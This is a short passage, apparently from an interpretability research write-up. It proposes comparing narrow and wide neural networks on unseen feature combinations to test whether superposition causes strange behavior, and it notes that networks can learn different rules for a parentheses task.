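Another experiment could measure what superposition contributes by training narrow and wide networks on the same data, then testing them on combinations of features that never occurred together in training. Strange behavior should become less common in wider networks if interference causes it, but not if it comes from a goal or a well-established heuristic. Researchers would first have to check that the networks had learned the same solution, since even networks of the same size sometimes learned different rules for parentheses.
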